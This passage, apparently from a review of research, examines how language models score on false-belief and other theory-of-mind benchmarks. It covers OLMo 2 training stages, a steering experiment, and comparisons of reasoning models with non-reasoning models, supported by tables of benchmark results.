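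Pythia 12B and OLMo 2 13B both chose the object's new location on about 64% of true-belief passages, where that was right. On false-belief passages, where it was wrong, Pythia 12B chose it 66% of the time and OLMo 2 13B 52%. Whether the character had seen the move made almost no difference to Pythia 12B's answers, but it had some effect on OLMo 2 13B's, even averaged over the whole run.

Scores improved only in models that were both large and trained on a lot of text. Every Pythia model stayed at chance, and OLMo 2 1B did not improve despite being trained on 4 trillion tokens. OLMo 2 7B and 13B improved late in training. In Rivière and colleagues' regression, the benefit of size grows with the number of training tokens.

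The contrast with Pythia is weak evidence for this, since the two families also learned from different kinds of text. OLMo 2's scores during its own training are better evidence. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven and colleagues found that OLMo 2 7B needed at least 300 billion tokens, about as many as Pythia was trained on in total, before it settled above chance on the battery as a whole. The same model learned grammar much sooner. Within 25 billion tokens it passed 80% on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. Its BLiMP accuracy then held steady, while its accuracy on the battery kept fluctuating.

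Kouwenhoven and colleagues also report scores at the last pretraining checkpoint and include a 32B model. Explicit passages are again the ones that use "thinks". Each percentage is based on 48 passages. The last two rows, calculated from the others, show how much more often the model chose the old location when the character had missed the move than when the character had seen it. A model whose choices did not depend on what the character saw would score zero in these rows, whichever location it chose more often.

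| Passages | 1B | 7B | 13B | 32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | 25% | 4% | 54% | 83% |
| False belief, explicit | 29% | 56% | 94% | 98% |
| True belief, implicit | 77% | 100% | 90% | 75% |
| True belief, explicit | 75% | 69% | 19% | 35% |
| Effect of what the character saw, implicit | 2 points | 4 points | 44 points | 58 points |
| Effect of what the character saw, explicit | 4 points | 25 points | 13 points | 33 points |

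The 13B model's 94% on explicit false-belief passages is weak evidence that it tracks beliefs, because it also chose the old location on 81% of the explicit true-belief passages. After the word "thinks", it nearly always answers with the old location. Its 54% on implicit false-belief passages is stronger evidence, because it chose the old location on only 10% of the matching true-belief passages. The 7B model's perfect score on implicit true-belief passages is equally weak evidence, since it also chose the new location on 96% of the implicit false-belief passages.

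By this measure, larger models do make more use of what the character saw, at least on implicit passages.

Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model's accuracy on explicit true-belief passages dropped suddenly near the end of pretraining, just as its accuracy on implicit false-belief passages jumped. Both changes mean the model had begun to choose the old location more often. Some of the late gain on false beliefs therefore comes from a change in the model's default answer rather than better tracking of who saw what.

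### Does story tracking come first?

Answering a false-belief question by reasoning requires keeping track of where the object was, where it went and who moved it. Rivière and colleagues tested these prerequisites separately. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and Marta moves it to the fridge. They added four endings that test only facts, such as where the wine was at the start of the story, where it was at the end, and who put it in each place. Applying these to every passage gave 768 items.

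In OLMo 2 13B, accuracy on the facts generally rose earlier than accuracy on beliefs and ended higher. The result is clearest for the two location questions. They have opposite answers, so a model that always named the fridge would get only one right, but the 13B model did well on both.

On the questions about people, however, the model answered correctly when asked who moved the wine to the fridge but not when asked who had put it in the garage, because it favoured Marta in both cases. A model that always named Marta would get the same results, so the correct answers about the move to the fridge are weak evidence that this model was tracking who did what. The bias remained when the researchers reworded the questions so that they differed only in the location named.

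A further test concerned Marta's own belief. She moved the wine herself, so she knows it is in the fridge whether or not David was watching. But when the passage ended with "Marta thinks", OLMo 2 13B gave the garage higher odds than the fridge, and those odds were higher when David had a false belief. The word "thinks" changed the odds by an estimated factor of about nine, and David's state of knowledge, which is irrelevant to the question, changed them by a factor of about two and a half.

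The order of development fits the idea that models learn to follow a story before they learn to follow beliefs about it, but a looser association between a character's absence, the word "thinks" and the old location would better explain OLMo 2 13B's errors. If the model worked out David's belief from a full account of events, that account should include David putting the wine in the garage, and the model shouldn't transfer his mistake to Marta.

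### Which pretraining text matters

Researchers can also use open training data to study where such abilities come from. In *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) studied OLMo 3 7B on SocialIQA, a multiple-choice test of social common sense. They estimated how much training on each of 5.7 million pretraining documents would push the model towards its answers on the test. They then averaged the estimates within 576 categories, each defined by a topic and a format. Such estimates are meaningful only if researchers can confirm that the model trained on the documents, as Ai2's *How a Georgia Tech team used the open Olmo stack* (2026) explains.

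Literature, writing about social life, and customer-support text had a positive influence on SocialIQA performance. Two science tests and a test of social-science knowledge depended more on technical documentation. To check for a causal link, Matlin and colleagues trained the base model to forget either the most influential documents within a topic or random documents on the same topic. SocialIQA accuracy fell further when the model forgot the influential ones. The same did not hold for the social-science test and one of the science tests, so the method of estimating influence does not reliably identify the text that affects performance.

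SocialIQA contains no Sally-Anne problems, so these results cannot show which text a model learns about false beliefs from. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest testing this directly by pretraining a model on data without standard false-belief stories.

### What SFT, DPO and RLVR add

Before post-training, OLMo 2 goes through mid-training, a shorter phase on specialised data that ends by merging several versions of the model into one. Kouwenhoven and colleagues compared scores at the start and end of this phase, counting a passage as correct only if the model answered both its explicit and implicit versions correctly. They saw no clear difference and left the phase out of their main analysis.

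There is some reason to think mid-training has an effect. The four scores for the 13B model in the table above average 64%, but in Trott and colleagues' 41-model study, the released base version, which has been through mid-training, was among those that reached about 74.5%. Kouwenhoven and colleagues also calculated word probabilities slightly differently, correcting for the chance that "book" is only the beginning of a longer word such as "bookshelf". Either difference could explain the ten-point gap.

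SFT and DPO raised false-belief accuracy somewhat in the smaller models and least in the 32B model, which had little room to improve. Kouwenhoven and colleagues plot most of these changes without giving numbers, but they describe the tuned 7B model as at ceiling on explicit false-belief passages, up from 56% at the end of pretraining. Rivière and colleagues found that the 13B model gained most on implicit false-belief passages, again mainly from SFT and DPO. They consider these passages the best test of belief tracking because no verb hints at the answer. The 13B model's accuracy on explicit passages barely changed in any stage after pretraining, so its score on explicit true-belief passages stayed poor.

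True-belief accuracy changed little in most cases, but it fell markedly over post-training in the 32B model, and it fell on implicit passages in the 1B model.

The 13B model improved on implicit false-belief passages without a reported loss on true-belief ones, so its answers came to depend more on what the character saw. The 1B model's false-belief accuracy rose and its true-belief accuracy fell, as would happen if it had simply started choosing the old location more often. The 32B model lost accuracy on true-belief passages and had little room to improve on false-belief ones, so post-training may have lowered its overall score.

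Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that the 32B model has learned the general plot of false-belief stories and answers from that pattern even when the character saw the move. That would fit the model's score of 35% on explicit true-belief passages before any post-training.

The lack of a separate gain from RLVR is weak evidence about reasoning models. In OLMo 2, RLVR is the last stage of training for an instruction-tuned model. It does not train the model to write long chains of thought, and the battery's scoring would not allow them anyway.

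### Were the passages in the training data?

A model trained on the 192 passages and their answers could score well from memory. Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched for the passages in the published training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3. They excluded sources such as code, mathematics and Wikipedia as unlikely to contain them. For web text, they searched the index of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for the addresses where the battery is stored. They found seven hits, but in each case the crawler had saved only the outer page, not the passages. They also searched the post-training data (437,000 examples for OLMo 2 and 3 million for OLMo 3) for exact copies of the stories and questions, and found none.

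This makes memorisation of the battery an unlikely explanation but doesn't rule it out, because the search would have missed a reworded passage or a copy at an unknown address. The training data also almost certainly include other stories in the Sally-Anne format, from which a model could learn the plot without seeing these particular passages.

### Steering a model with a "think" direction

The scores suggest that the word "thinks" pushes models towards the old location, but a correlation between wording and answers doesn't show what happens inside the model. Kouwenhoven and colleagues therefore intervened on the activations of OLMo 2 7B Instruct, the numbers that each layer of the network computes and passes to the next. They proceeded as follows:

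1. They took pairs of passages that were identical except for the ending, for example "David thinks the wine is in the" and "David goes to get the wine from the".
2. They ran both through the model and recorded the activations at the last word, in layers 8 to 16.
3. They subtracted the activations for the implicit passage from those for the explicit one. The result is a vector, a direction in the space of possible activations, which they call the think vector.
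4. They added this vector to the activations while the model processed a test passage, or subtracted it, and checked whether the answer changed.

To prevent details of a story from leaking into the vector, they built it each time from the other 11 scenarios. Steering worked best at layers 10 to 12, with these effects on accuracy:

| Passages | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, implicit | Higher | Lower |
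| False belief, explicit | Lower | Lower |
| True belief, implicit | Lower | Higher |
| True belief, explicit | Little change | Higher |

Subtracting the vector moved the answers towards the new location on all four kinds of passage. Adding it moved them towards the old location on both kinds of implicit passage. The passages themselves stayed the same, so the change in activations must have caused the change in answers. The exception is the explicit false-belief passages, where adding the vector should have helped or done nothing but instead lowered accuracy. Kouwenhoven and colleagues point out that accuracy there was already at ceiling and that adding "thinks" a second time may disrupt the model.

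Strengthening the vector shifts the model's answer in one direction regardless of what David saw. If the vector represented what he believes, strengthening it should make the model more accurate whether his belief was true or false. The experiment therefore identifies a cause of the bias, not a mechanism for tracking beliefs. Some of the effect could also come from differences between the paired endings beyond the verb, since one describes a state of mind and the other an action, and "in" becomes "from". Because the team steered only the finished 7B model, the experiment does not show when the direction first appeared in training.

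### Separating one stage from the next

Each training stage starts from the model that the previous stage produced. Suppose a base model scores 50%, the SFT version 60%, the DPO version 66% and the RLVR version 66%. Post-training as a whole adds 16 points, but RLVR adds none. Someone who compared only the base and final versions might credit RLVR with a gain that came entirely from SFT and DPO.

Most comparisons between base and tuned models measure the cumulative effect of post-training, not the effect of each stage. Kouwenhoven and colleagues say this about their own 17-model regression. In Tsvilodub and colleagues' sample of 48 models, "fine-tuned" could mean instruction tuning, RLHF or both, depending on the model. Aoshima and Akiyama also treat post-training as a single step in their five before-and-after pairs, so the losses they found could have arisen at any point within it.

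Stage-by-stage scores measure the effect of each training stage only on a model that has already been through the earlier ones. In the example, DPO added 6 points to a model that had already had SFT. Applied directly to the base model, it might add more, because there would be more room to improve, or less, because the model could not yet follow requests. Finding out would require a separate training run without SFT.

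OLMo 3 makes such tests possible. According to the model page for Ai2's *Olmo 3 32B Think DPO*, there are public checkpoints after SFT, DPO and RLVR for the 7B instruction-tuned and reasoning models, which share a base model, and for the 32B reasoning model. Ai2 has also released 7B models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model. Testing these would separate the effect of reinforcement learning from that of SFT and DPO. Kouwenhoven and colleagues ran the battery on OLMo 3's stages but reported only results pooled with other model families.

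Stage-by-stage scores on false-belief tests do not appear to exist for OLMo 3 or for Tülu 3, which is Ai2's post-training of Llama 3.1 with the same sequence of SFT, DPO and RLVR. OLMo 2's SFT data are a version of the Tülu 3 mixture, so its results give at least a hint of how Tülu 3 would score. For models above 32 billion parameters, the available comparisons cover only the base and finished versions.

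## Do reasoning models score higher than comparable models without reasoning?

Some reasoning models score well above instruction-tuned models that answer immediately. But reasoning models do not consistently outscore instruction-tuned models prompted to think step by step, and they score lower on some benchmarks. The evidence comes from benchmarks where models generate their answers, because log-probability scoring does not let a model write a chain of thought first.

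### Three different comparisons

Researchers describe three kinds of comparison as "reasoning against non-reasoning", and each measures something different.

Comparing one Qwen3 model's scores with thinking on and off measures the effect of generating a chain of thought before answering. It doesn't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the model has had that training in both modes.

DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 share a base model but had different post-training. Of the pairs tested on these benchmarks, this one comes closest to isolating reasoning training, though it still compares two post-training methods because V3 had its own. R1 also writes a long chain of thought by default, and V3 does not. Suppose V3 scored 60% when it answered at once and 70% when told to reason first, and R1 scored 72%. R1 would be 12 points ahead of V3 answering at once, but V3 could gain 10 of those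 points by writing a chain of thought.

OpenAI made both GPT-4o and o3, but a gap between their scores could result from differences in size, training text or base model as easily as from reasoning training.

### GPT-4o against o1, o3-mini and R1

Kim, Sclar and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Theory-of-Mind Reasoning for Large Language Models*, tested reasoning models alongside GPT-4o, with and without a chain-of-thought prompt. Kim and Sclar had earlier led the work on FANToM. They used modified versions of four benchmarks:

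- ToMi, with the template sentences reworded by GPT-3 so that the actions are harder to recognise (600 questions).
- BigToM, after 510 online participants had re-annotated a sample of 600 scenarios. Only the 249 items with more than 90% agreement stayed in.
- FANToM, with 64 conversations and 1,086 questions. The main score is the all-or-nothing one for whole sets of questions.
- MMToM-QA, in text only, with 200 questions. Letters replace the names of rooms and objects, because some objects were in odd places, such as a remote control in a fridge.

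All scores in the table are percentages. "Effort" is an OpenAI setting that controls how long the model reasons. QwQ is an early reasoning model from Alibaba.

| Model | ToMi, false belief | ToMi, true belief | ToMi, average | BigToM | FANToM | MMToM-QA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.5 | 80.5 | 59.5 | 98.0 | 11.1 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o, chain-of-thought prompt | 76.0 | 58.0 | 67.0 | 98.0 | 40.7 | 56.0 |
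| o1-preview | 100.0 | 36.0 | 68.0 | 98.3 | 44.4 | 70.4 |
| o1, medium effort | 96.0 | 45.5 | 70.8 | 98.8 | 30.2 | 76.0 |
| o1, high effort | 97.0 | 49.0 | 73.0 | 98.8 | 37.9 | 76.5 |
| o3-mini, low effort | 62.5 | 65.5 | 64.0 | 95.2 | 0.0 | 55.0 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 99.5 | 28.5 | 64.0 | 97.2 | 1.9 | 71.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 77.0 | 59.5 | 68.3 | 96.8 | 37.9 | 49.0 |
| QwQ 32B preview | 27.5 | 90.0 | 58.8 | 93.6 | 0.0 | 51.5 |

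The table's 56.0% average for GPT-4o with the chain-of-thought prompt on MMToM-QA is probably a misprint. The model scored 82.3% on questions about beliefs and 56.1% on questions about goals. The benchmark has about equal numbers of each, so the average should be about 69%.

BigToM cannot distinguish these models, because the scores of GPT-4o and o1 at high effort differ by only two questions. The filter probably made the test easier, since people often disagree on the backward-belief questions. *AutoToM* (2025) reports that GPT-4o scored 82.4% on a version of BigToM without this filter, and about 63% on the backward-belief questions in that version.

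Scores on FANToM vary widely, but reasoning models do not consistently score higher than models without reasoning. R1 and o1 score far above plain GPT-4o, while o3-mini and QwQ score at or near zero. Size may explain part of this, since o3-mini is smaller than o1. Chain-of-thought prompting does not guarantee a high score either. It raised Llama 3.3 70B from 0 to 11.3% and Qwen 2.5 72B from 0 to only 1.9%.

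The ranking on FANToM also depends on the type of question. R1 scored higher than GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt on questions about who could answer a factual question (62.1% to 53.7%), but lower on questions about who knew a stated fact (48.1% to 71.2%).

### Gains on false beliefs, losses on true beliefs

On the false-belief questions in ToMi, the reasoning model o3-mini scored 99.5% at high effort, while plain GPT-4o scored 38.5%. On the true-belief questions, o3-mini scored 28.5% and GPT-4o scored 80.5%. o3-mini therefore leads by 61 points on false-belief questions, but by only 4.5 points when the two kinds of question are averaged.

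If o3-mini always named either the old or the new location, it chose the old one on 99.5% of the false-belief questions and 71.5% of the true-belief questions, a difference of 28 percentage points. GPT-4o chose the old location on 38.5% and 19.5%, a difference of 19 points. o3-mini, the reasoning model, was therefore somewhat more sensitive to what the character saw, but the main difference between the models is o3-mini's much stronger preference for the old location.

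At low effort, o3-mini was balanced, scoring 62.5% on false beliefs and 65.5% on true ones, with the same 64.0% average. The extra reasoning changed which location it favoured but did not improve its ability to tell the two situations apart. o1 did better. At high effort, its answers shifted by 46 points depending on what the character saw, the largest effect for any model in the table, although it still got about half of the true-belief questions wrong.

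Kim and colleagues suggest studying how reinforcement learning influences this trade-off. Their own figures show that reinforcement learning is not needed to produce it. When they gave GPT-4o a chain-of-thought prompt, its false-belief score rose by 37.5 points and its true-belief score fell by 22.5. The same prompt moved the other three instruction-tuned models in the same direction:

| Model | Change on false belief | Change on true belief |
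|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +37.5 | −22.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +27.0 | −20.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | +24.0 | −3.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +22.0 | −7.5 |

Writing a chain of thought is therefore enough to make a model more likely to attribute false beliefs. Reasoning training may strengthen this tendency. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar tendency in reasoning models on the 192 passages, even though the models wrote nothing. QwQ is an exception. It scored 27.5% on false beliefs and 90.0% on true ones, a more extreme version of the pattern in plain instruction-tuned models.

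Some of the lost true-belief points may result from ambiguous stories. Gandhi and colleagues had criticized ToMi for often leaving it unclear who perceived what. If a story does not establish that a character was watching, a model that reasons about this at length may infer that she missed the move, which the benchmark scores as an error.

### Which baseline is the right one?

Two groups have drawn opposite conclusions from these scores. Kim and colleagues conclude that reasoning models do not consistently outperform ordinary models with a chain-of-thought prompt, and take this as a sign that training on mathematics and programming does not generalise to social reasoning. De Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn (2026) reprint the scores in *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* and conclude that reasoning models significantly outperform most non-reasoning models on most of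 the benchmarks, though GPT-4o is sometimes comparable.

The reprint omits every row with a chain-of-thought prompt. The next table shows how much those rows affect the lead of two reasoning models over GPT-4o, in percentage points. It uses the corrected figure of about 69% for GPT-4o's prompted score on MMToM-QA.

| Benchmark | o1 (high effort), over plain GPT-4o | o1 (high effort), over prompted GPT-4o | R1, over plain GPT-4o | R1, over prompted GPT-4o |
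|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToMi, average | +13.5 | +6.0 | +8.8 | +1.3 |
| BigToM | +0.8 | +0.8 | −1.2 | −1.2 |
| FANToM | +26.8 | −2.8 | +26.8 | −2.8 |
| MMToM-QA | +20.0 | about +7 | −7.5 | about −20 |

The reasoning model o1 scores much higher than plain GPT-4o on three benchmarks. It scores modestly higher than prompted GPT-4o on two benchmarks and ties with it on the other two. The FANToM percentages are consistent with about 54 scored sets, so a score near 40% has a standard error of almost 7 points. That sample is large enough to show that o1 and GPT-4o with a chain-of-thought prompt both beat plain GPT-4o, but too small to show which of the two is better.

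De Haan and colleagues attribute reasoning models' large lead on FANToM to consistency. They argue that reasoning training makes models slip less often, and under all-or-nothing scoring even occasional slips lower scores a lot. This plausibly explains why FANToM shows the widest gap, but GPT-4o reached the same level of consistency with a prompt and no reasoning training. De Haan and colleagues list the lack of a comparison with other ways of using computation at answer time as a limitation.

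The two conclusions are compatible because they use different baselines. When given only the question, o1 scored higher than GPT-4o on these tests. Most of that lead disappears when o1 is compared with a model that also writes out its reasoning, which is the comparison needed to measure what reasoning training contributes.

The claim that mathematical training does not generalise goes beyond the data. Kim and colleagues did not compare reasoning and non-reasoning models built on the same base model. They tested R1 but not V3, and GPT-4o is a poor substitute for V3. They also could not know how the models underlying o1 and o3-mini compare with GPT-4o. A reasoning model built on a weaker base could gain a lot from its training and still only match GPT-4o. The reasoning models also needed extra formatting instructions and scored significantly lower without them, so some of their remaining errors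 may also be due to formatting.

A third possible baseline is GPT-4o with thought-tracing, a method Kim and colleagues developed in the same work. The model divides a story into steps and writes four hypotheses about a character's thoughts at each one. It weights each hypothesis by how well it explains what the character does next, then answers the question using a summary of the hypotheses. With both thought-tracing and a chain-of-thought prompt, GPT-4o scored 54.7% on FANToM, ten points above the best reasoning model, and 74.3% on ToMi, just above o1. On MMToM-QA it scored 69.0%, below o1. The researchers had an interest in their own method doing well, but the result shows that GPT-4o could do much better on FANToM than its plain score of 11.1%.

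### Five pairings on three benchmarks

Gong and colleagues tested nine models in five pairs. GPT-4o is paired with both o4-mini and o3, so the five results are not fully independent. Each cell gives the non-reasoning model's percent accuracy, followed by the reasoning model's.

| Pairing | ToMBench | ToMATO | Hi-ToM |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o4-mini | 79.7 → 80.3 | 82.2 → 79.2 | 60.7 → 54.7 |
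| GPT-4o → o3 | 79.7 → 81.8 | 82.2 → 81.7 | 60.7 → 74.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 → R1 | 76.3 → 80.1 | 78.2 → 74.9 | 69.4 → 54.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off → on | 67.4 → 72.9 | 70.5 → 64.8 | 55.8 → 48.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking off → on | 75.4 → 77.5 | 73.2 → 71.4 | 58.6 → 68.0 |

The reasoning model scores higher in all five pairings on ToMBench, but lower in all five on ToMATO and in three of five on Hi-ToM. Most gaps on ToMBench and ToMATO are small, and the half-point difference between GPT-4o and o3 on ToMATO is effectively a tie. The large gaps are on Hi-ToM, where some favor the reasoning model and others favor the model without reasoning.

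On ToMBench, the gains are most consistent for beliefs and emotions, where the reasoning model scores higher in every pairing. Turning on thinking raised Qwen3-8B's belief score from 65.6% to 83.3%, and R1 scored 90.2% against V3's 81.2%. Gong and colleagues also report a consistent advantage for intentions, but in their detailed scores, o4-mini and Qwen3-32B with thinking both scored slightly below their non-reasoning counterparts. Results for desires are mixed, and Qwen3-32B dropped from 68.9% to 65.0% with thinking on.

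Most of Qwen3-8B's drop on ToMATO with thinking on came from second-order questions. Its accuracy on second-order beliefs fell from 59.5% to 49.3%, while its accuracy on first-order beliefs stayed at about 72%. R1 scored lower than V3 on both first- and second-order questions. The answer key may also contribute to these losses, since a chain of thought can lead a model to interpret a conversation in a sensible way that doesn't match the private thoughts behind the key.

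The order of the question matters even more on Hi-ToM:

| Order | GPT-4o | o4-mini | o3 | V3 | R1 | Qwen3-8B, off | Qwen3-8B, on | Qwen3-32B, off | Qwen3-32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9 | 100.0 | 99.6 | 97.9 | 98.8 | 84.6 | 85.0 | 97.1 | 100.0 |
| 1 | 69.2 | 73.1 | 91.2 | 65.0 | 76.2 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 62.9 | 77.5 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 46.0 | 73.3 | 60.0 | 50.8 | 52.9 | 42.1 | 54.6 | 60.0 |
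| 3 | 40.8 | 29.3 | 62.5 | 63.3 | 29.2 | 37.9 | 24.6 | 37.9 | 57.9 |
| 4 | 38.3 | 24.9 | 46.7 | 60.8 | 19.6 | 36.7 | 20.8 | 40.4 | 44.6 |

On first-order questions, the reasoning model scores higher in all five pairings, by as much as 22 points for o3. At every order from the second upwards, o3 and Qwen3-32B with thinking still score higher than the models they are paired with, while o4-mini, R1 and Qwen3-8B with thinking score lower.

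R1 and V3 differ most. On fourth-order questions, R1 scored 19.6% and V3 scored 60.8%. R1's score is below the 22.2% that a model could get by repeating the correct first-order answer. V3 scored almost as high on fourth-order questions as on first-order ones, whereas every other model's scores fell steadily, or nearly so, as the order increased. This is possibly because V3 used the first-to-leave shortcut, which works at any order in stories without deceptive claims, but Gong and colleagues do not test this.

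R1's fourth-order score may also be too low because an output limit cut off its reasoning on some questions before it gave an answer. Gong and colleagues limited outputs to 2,048 tokens wherever a model allowed it, which is about 8,000 characters of English text at roughly four characters per token. R1's wrong answers on Hi-ToM cluster between 8,000 and 10,000 characters. Any errors caused by the limit would be weak evidence of how well R1 can track nested beliefs.

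### Were the non-reasoning models told to reason?

Gong and colleagues' scores have a less visible version of the baseline problem. Their main Hi-ToM scores for non-reasoning models appear to average results with and without a chain-of-thought prompt, though they do not say so. In a separate analysis comparing the two kinds of prompt, V3 scored 66.5% without chain of thought and 72.3% with it. The mean, 69.4%, is exactly its overall score in the main comparison. Qwen3-32B with thinking off scored 52.5% and 64.7%, and the mean, 58.6%, also matches its main score.

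The average doesn't show how much the result depends on the prompt. Qwen3-32B scored 68.0% in thinking mode, 15.5 points higher than with a plain prompt and no thinking, but only 3.3 points higher than with a chain-of-thought prompt. The pattern is the same for GPT-4o and o1. DeepSeek's R1 scored lower than V3 either way, by 11.6 points without the chain-of-thought prompt and 17.4 with it.

Qwen3-32B's success at high orders also appears unstable. At order 4, both modes gave the right answer 58 times, only the thinking mode 49 times, and only the non-thinking mode 39 times. The thinking mode's net gain of ten right answers out of 240 could be due to chance. At least one mode was right in 146 cases (61%), well above either mode alone. Gong and colleagues take this as support for models that adjust how much they reason to each question. It could also mean that both modes are partly guessing,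 because two unreliable solvers with similar scores will often be right on different items.

Scores for the same model also vary between studies. *AutoToM* reports that GPT-4o scores 50.0% on Hi-ToM overall and 25.0% at order 4, while Gong and colleagues report 60.7% and 38.3%. On MMToM-QA, *AutoToM* reports 44.0% for plain GPT-4o, 12.5 points lower than Kim and colleagues, who had altered the questions. These differences are as large as many of the gaps between reasoning and non-reasoning models, so it is unreliable to compare a reasoning model's score from one study with its non-reasoning counterpart's score from another. This is a particular problem for OpenToM, because nobody seems to have published scores for a matched pair.

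### Models from late 2025 and 2026

All the reasoning models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones do better on some tasks. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) compares GPT-5 with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on a false-belief task that psychologists had used with adults. The models estimated how likely a character was to look in each of several containers. GPT-5 assigned a probability of about 100% to the container that matched the character's belief, in every condition and at low, medium and high reasoning effort. GPT-4o assigned that container 43% when the story didn't state the object's new location and about 77% when it did.

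GPT-5 did clearly better than GPT-4o here, but the two are different products released more than a year apart. The correct answer was also the old location in every condition, so a model with o3-mini's tendency to choose old locations would do equally well.

Reasoning models of the same generation can differ widely. *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) tests whether models can plan actions that give others particular beliefs. On its false-belief tasks, Claude 3.5 Haiku had the lowest reported scores, with no variance, which means it failed every time. Adding the published differences to that zero gives success rates of about 80% for GPT-5, 55% for people, 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 36% for Claude Opus 4.1 and 34% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so reasoning training alone does not explain GPT-5's result. *OmniToM* (2026) also reports large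 differences between model families, but it has no matched pairs of models with and without reasoning. In one breakdown of its false-belief story scores, GPT-5 scored 88.9 and Mistral Small 24B, an ordinary instruction-tuned model, scored 85.8.

Models that answer directly have also improved, which leaves reasoning less room to raise scores. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) gave 22 models more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions from 46 kinds of task and told them to output only the letter of the answer. Llama 2 models from 2023 scored 45% to 55%, and the best models of late 2025, including GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, passed 80%. On the kinds of task that earlier benchmarks covered, the models' average accuracy was 90% to 100% for most questions. A reasoning model and a comparable model without reasoning would score almost the same on those questions, whatever effect reasoning training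 had. Scores have more room to rise on the new tasks, and on questions about what another person can perceive, where the median score was about 20%.

Hi-ToM is also no longer hard for models that get enough help. In *Mind the Perspective* (Lei, Hu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 answered every question correctly, up to fourth order, with a procedure for tracking what each character sees. The model first turns the story into a sequence of states, such as who is in the room and where the object is. For a question about what Elizabeth thinks Isabella thinks, it reconstructs the story as Elizabeth saw it, keeping her last belief wherever she saw nothing new. It then reconstructs Isabella's view from within Elizabeth's version and reads the answer off the final state. The procedure supplies the rules for who can see what and carries beliefs forward partly by fixed computation, so the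 perfect score reflects both the model and the procedure.

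## Does longer reasoning help or hurt?

On Hi-ToM, some reasoning models score lower when they reason for longer, but an output limit may have cut off many of their answers. On other theory-of-mind tests, the amount of reasoning has no consistent effect. On one new set of deeply nested questions, reasoning before answering raised scores by about 40 points.

### Changing how much a model reasons

Gong and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning while keeping the questions the same, using OpenAI's effort setting for o3. o3's accuracy on Hi-ToM fell from 83.8% at the lowest setting to 69.3% at the highest, a drop far too large to be chance on a benchmark of 1,200 items. Its lead over GPT-4o, which scored 60.7%, was therefore 23 points at the lowest effort but only 9 at the highest. More effort also lowered o4-mini's accuracy on Hi-ToM, but it made almost no difference to either model on ToMATO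 and ToMBench.

At low effort, o3 probably scored close to the highest it could. Hi-ToM contains every question twice, once with a chain-of-thought prompt and once without. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the answer key gives the two copies different answers for 138 of the 600 questions. A model that answers both copies the same way can be right on only one of them, so its score on the full set cannot exceed 88.5%. At fourth order, where 55 of the 120 questions have conflicting answers, the ceiling is about 77%. These errors in the key lower every model's score, but they don't explain why o3 would do worse with more effort.

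Gong and colleagues directly limited how long the Qwen3 models could think. When the chain of thought reached a set number of tokens, their program inserted the end-of-thinking marker, which forced the model to answer. Qwen3-8B scored 70.6% on Hi-ToM with a limit of 1,500 tokens, compared with 48.1% without one, though the paper elsewhere gives 1,000 tokens as the best limit for this model. Qwen3-32B did best on Hi-ToM with a limit of 2,000 tokens. The effect on ToMATO was small. A limit of 1,000 tokens raised Qwen3-32B's score from 71.4% to 72.8%, still below the 73.2% it scored with thinking off.

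Gong and colleagues describe long reasoning as harmful on complex theory-of-mind tasks. Some reasoning helped in their tests, since Qwen3-8B scored 15 points higher with up to 1,500 tokens of thinking than with none. The harm came after the first 1,500 tokens.

### Stopping at the third "wait"

No single limit was best for every model and benchmark, so Gong and colleagues looked for a better signal of when to stop. Reasoning models often write "wait" before they recheck a step or try another approach. Their method, Slow-to-Fast, counts these words and, when the model is about to write its third "wait", inserts an instruction to choose an answer by intuition.

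The table shows percent accuracy without and with this method. The R1-Distill models are smaller Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on R1's output.

| Model | Hi-ToM | ToMATO | ToMBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1 → 55.7 | 64.8 → 70.0 | 72.9 → 73.1 |
| Qwen3-32B, thinking on | 68.0 → 68.2 | 71.4 → 72.4 | 77.5 → 77.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 35.3 → 39.7 | 49.0 → 50.5 | 55.9 → 56.0 |
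| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 57.1 → 70.1 | 70.6 → 70.8 | 77.3 → 76.9 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 39.6 → 45.1 | 58.6 → 57.8 | 65.5 → 62.6 |

Four of the five models gained at least four points on Hi-ToM. Apart from Qwen3-8B's five-point gain on ToMATO, the changes on the other two benchmarks were small, and some were losses.

Qwen3-8B's gains only returned it to its scores with thinking off, 55.8% on Hi-ToM and 70.5% on ToMATO. The 1,500-token limit had raised its Hi-ToM score 15 points further. If repeated second-guessing were the main problem, stopping it should have worked about as well as limiting tokens. It may have worked less well because a third "wait" can come before the model has worked through the story, or because a chain with few "waits" can still run too long.

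### Hiding the answer options

When Gong and colleagues read the reasoning behind wrong answers, they found models going through the options and looking for reasons to pick one, instead of following the story to its end. So they removed the 15 options from Hi-ToM. Answers are still easy to mark without them, because the correct answer is always a container named in the story.

| Model | With options | Without options |
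|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 54.9% | 69.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking on | 48.1% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking off | 55.7% | 51.0% |

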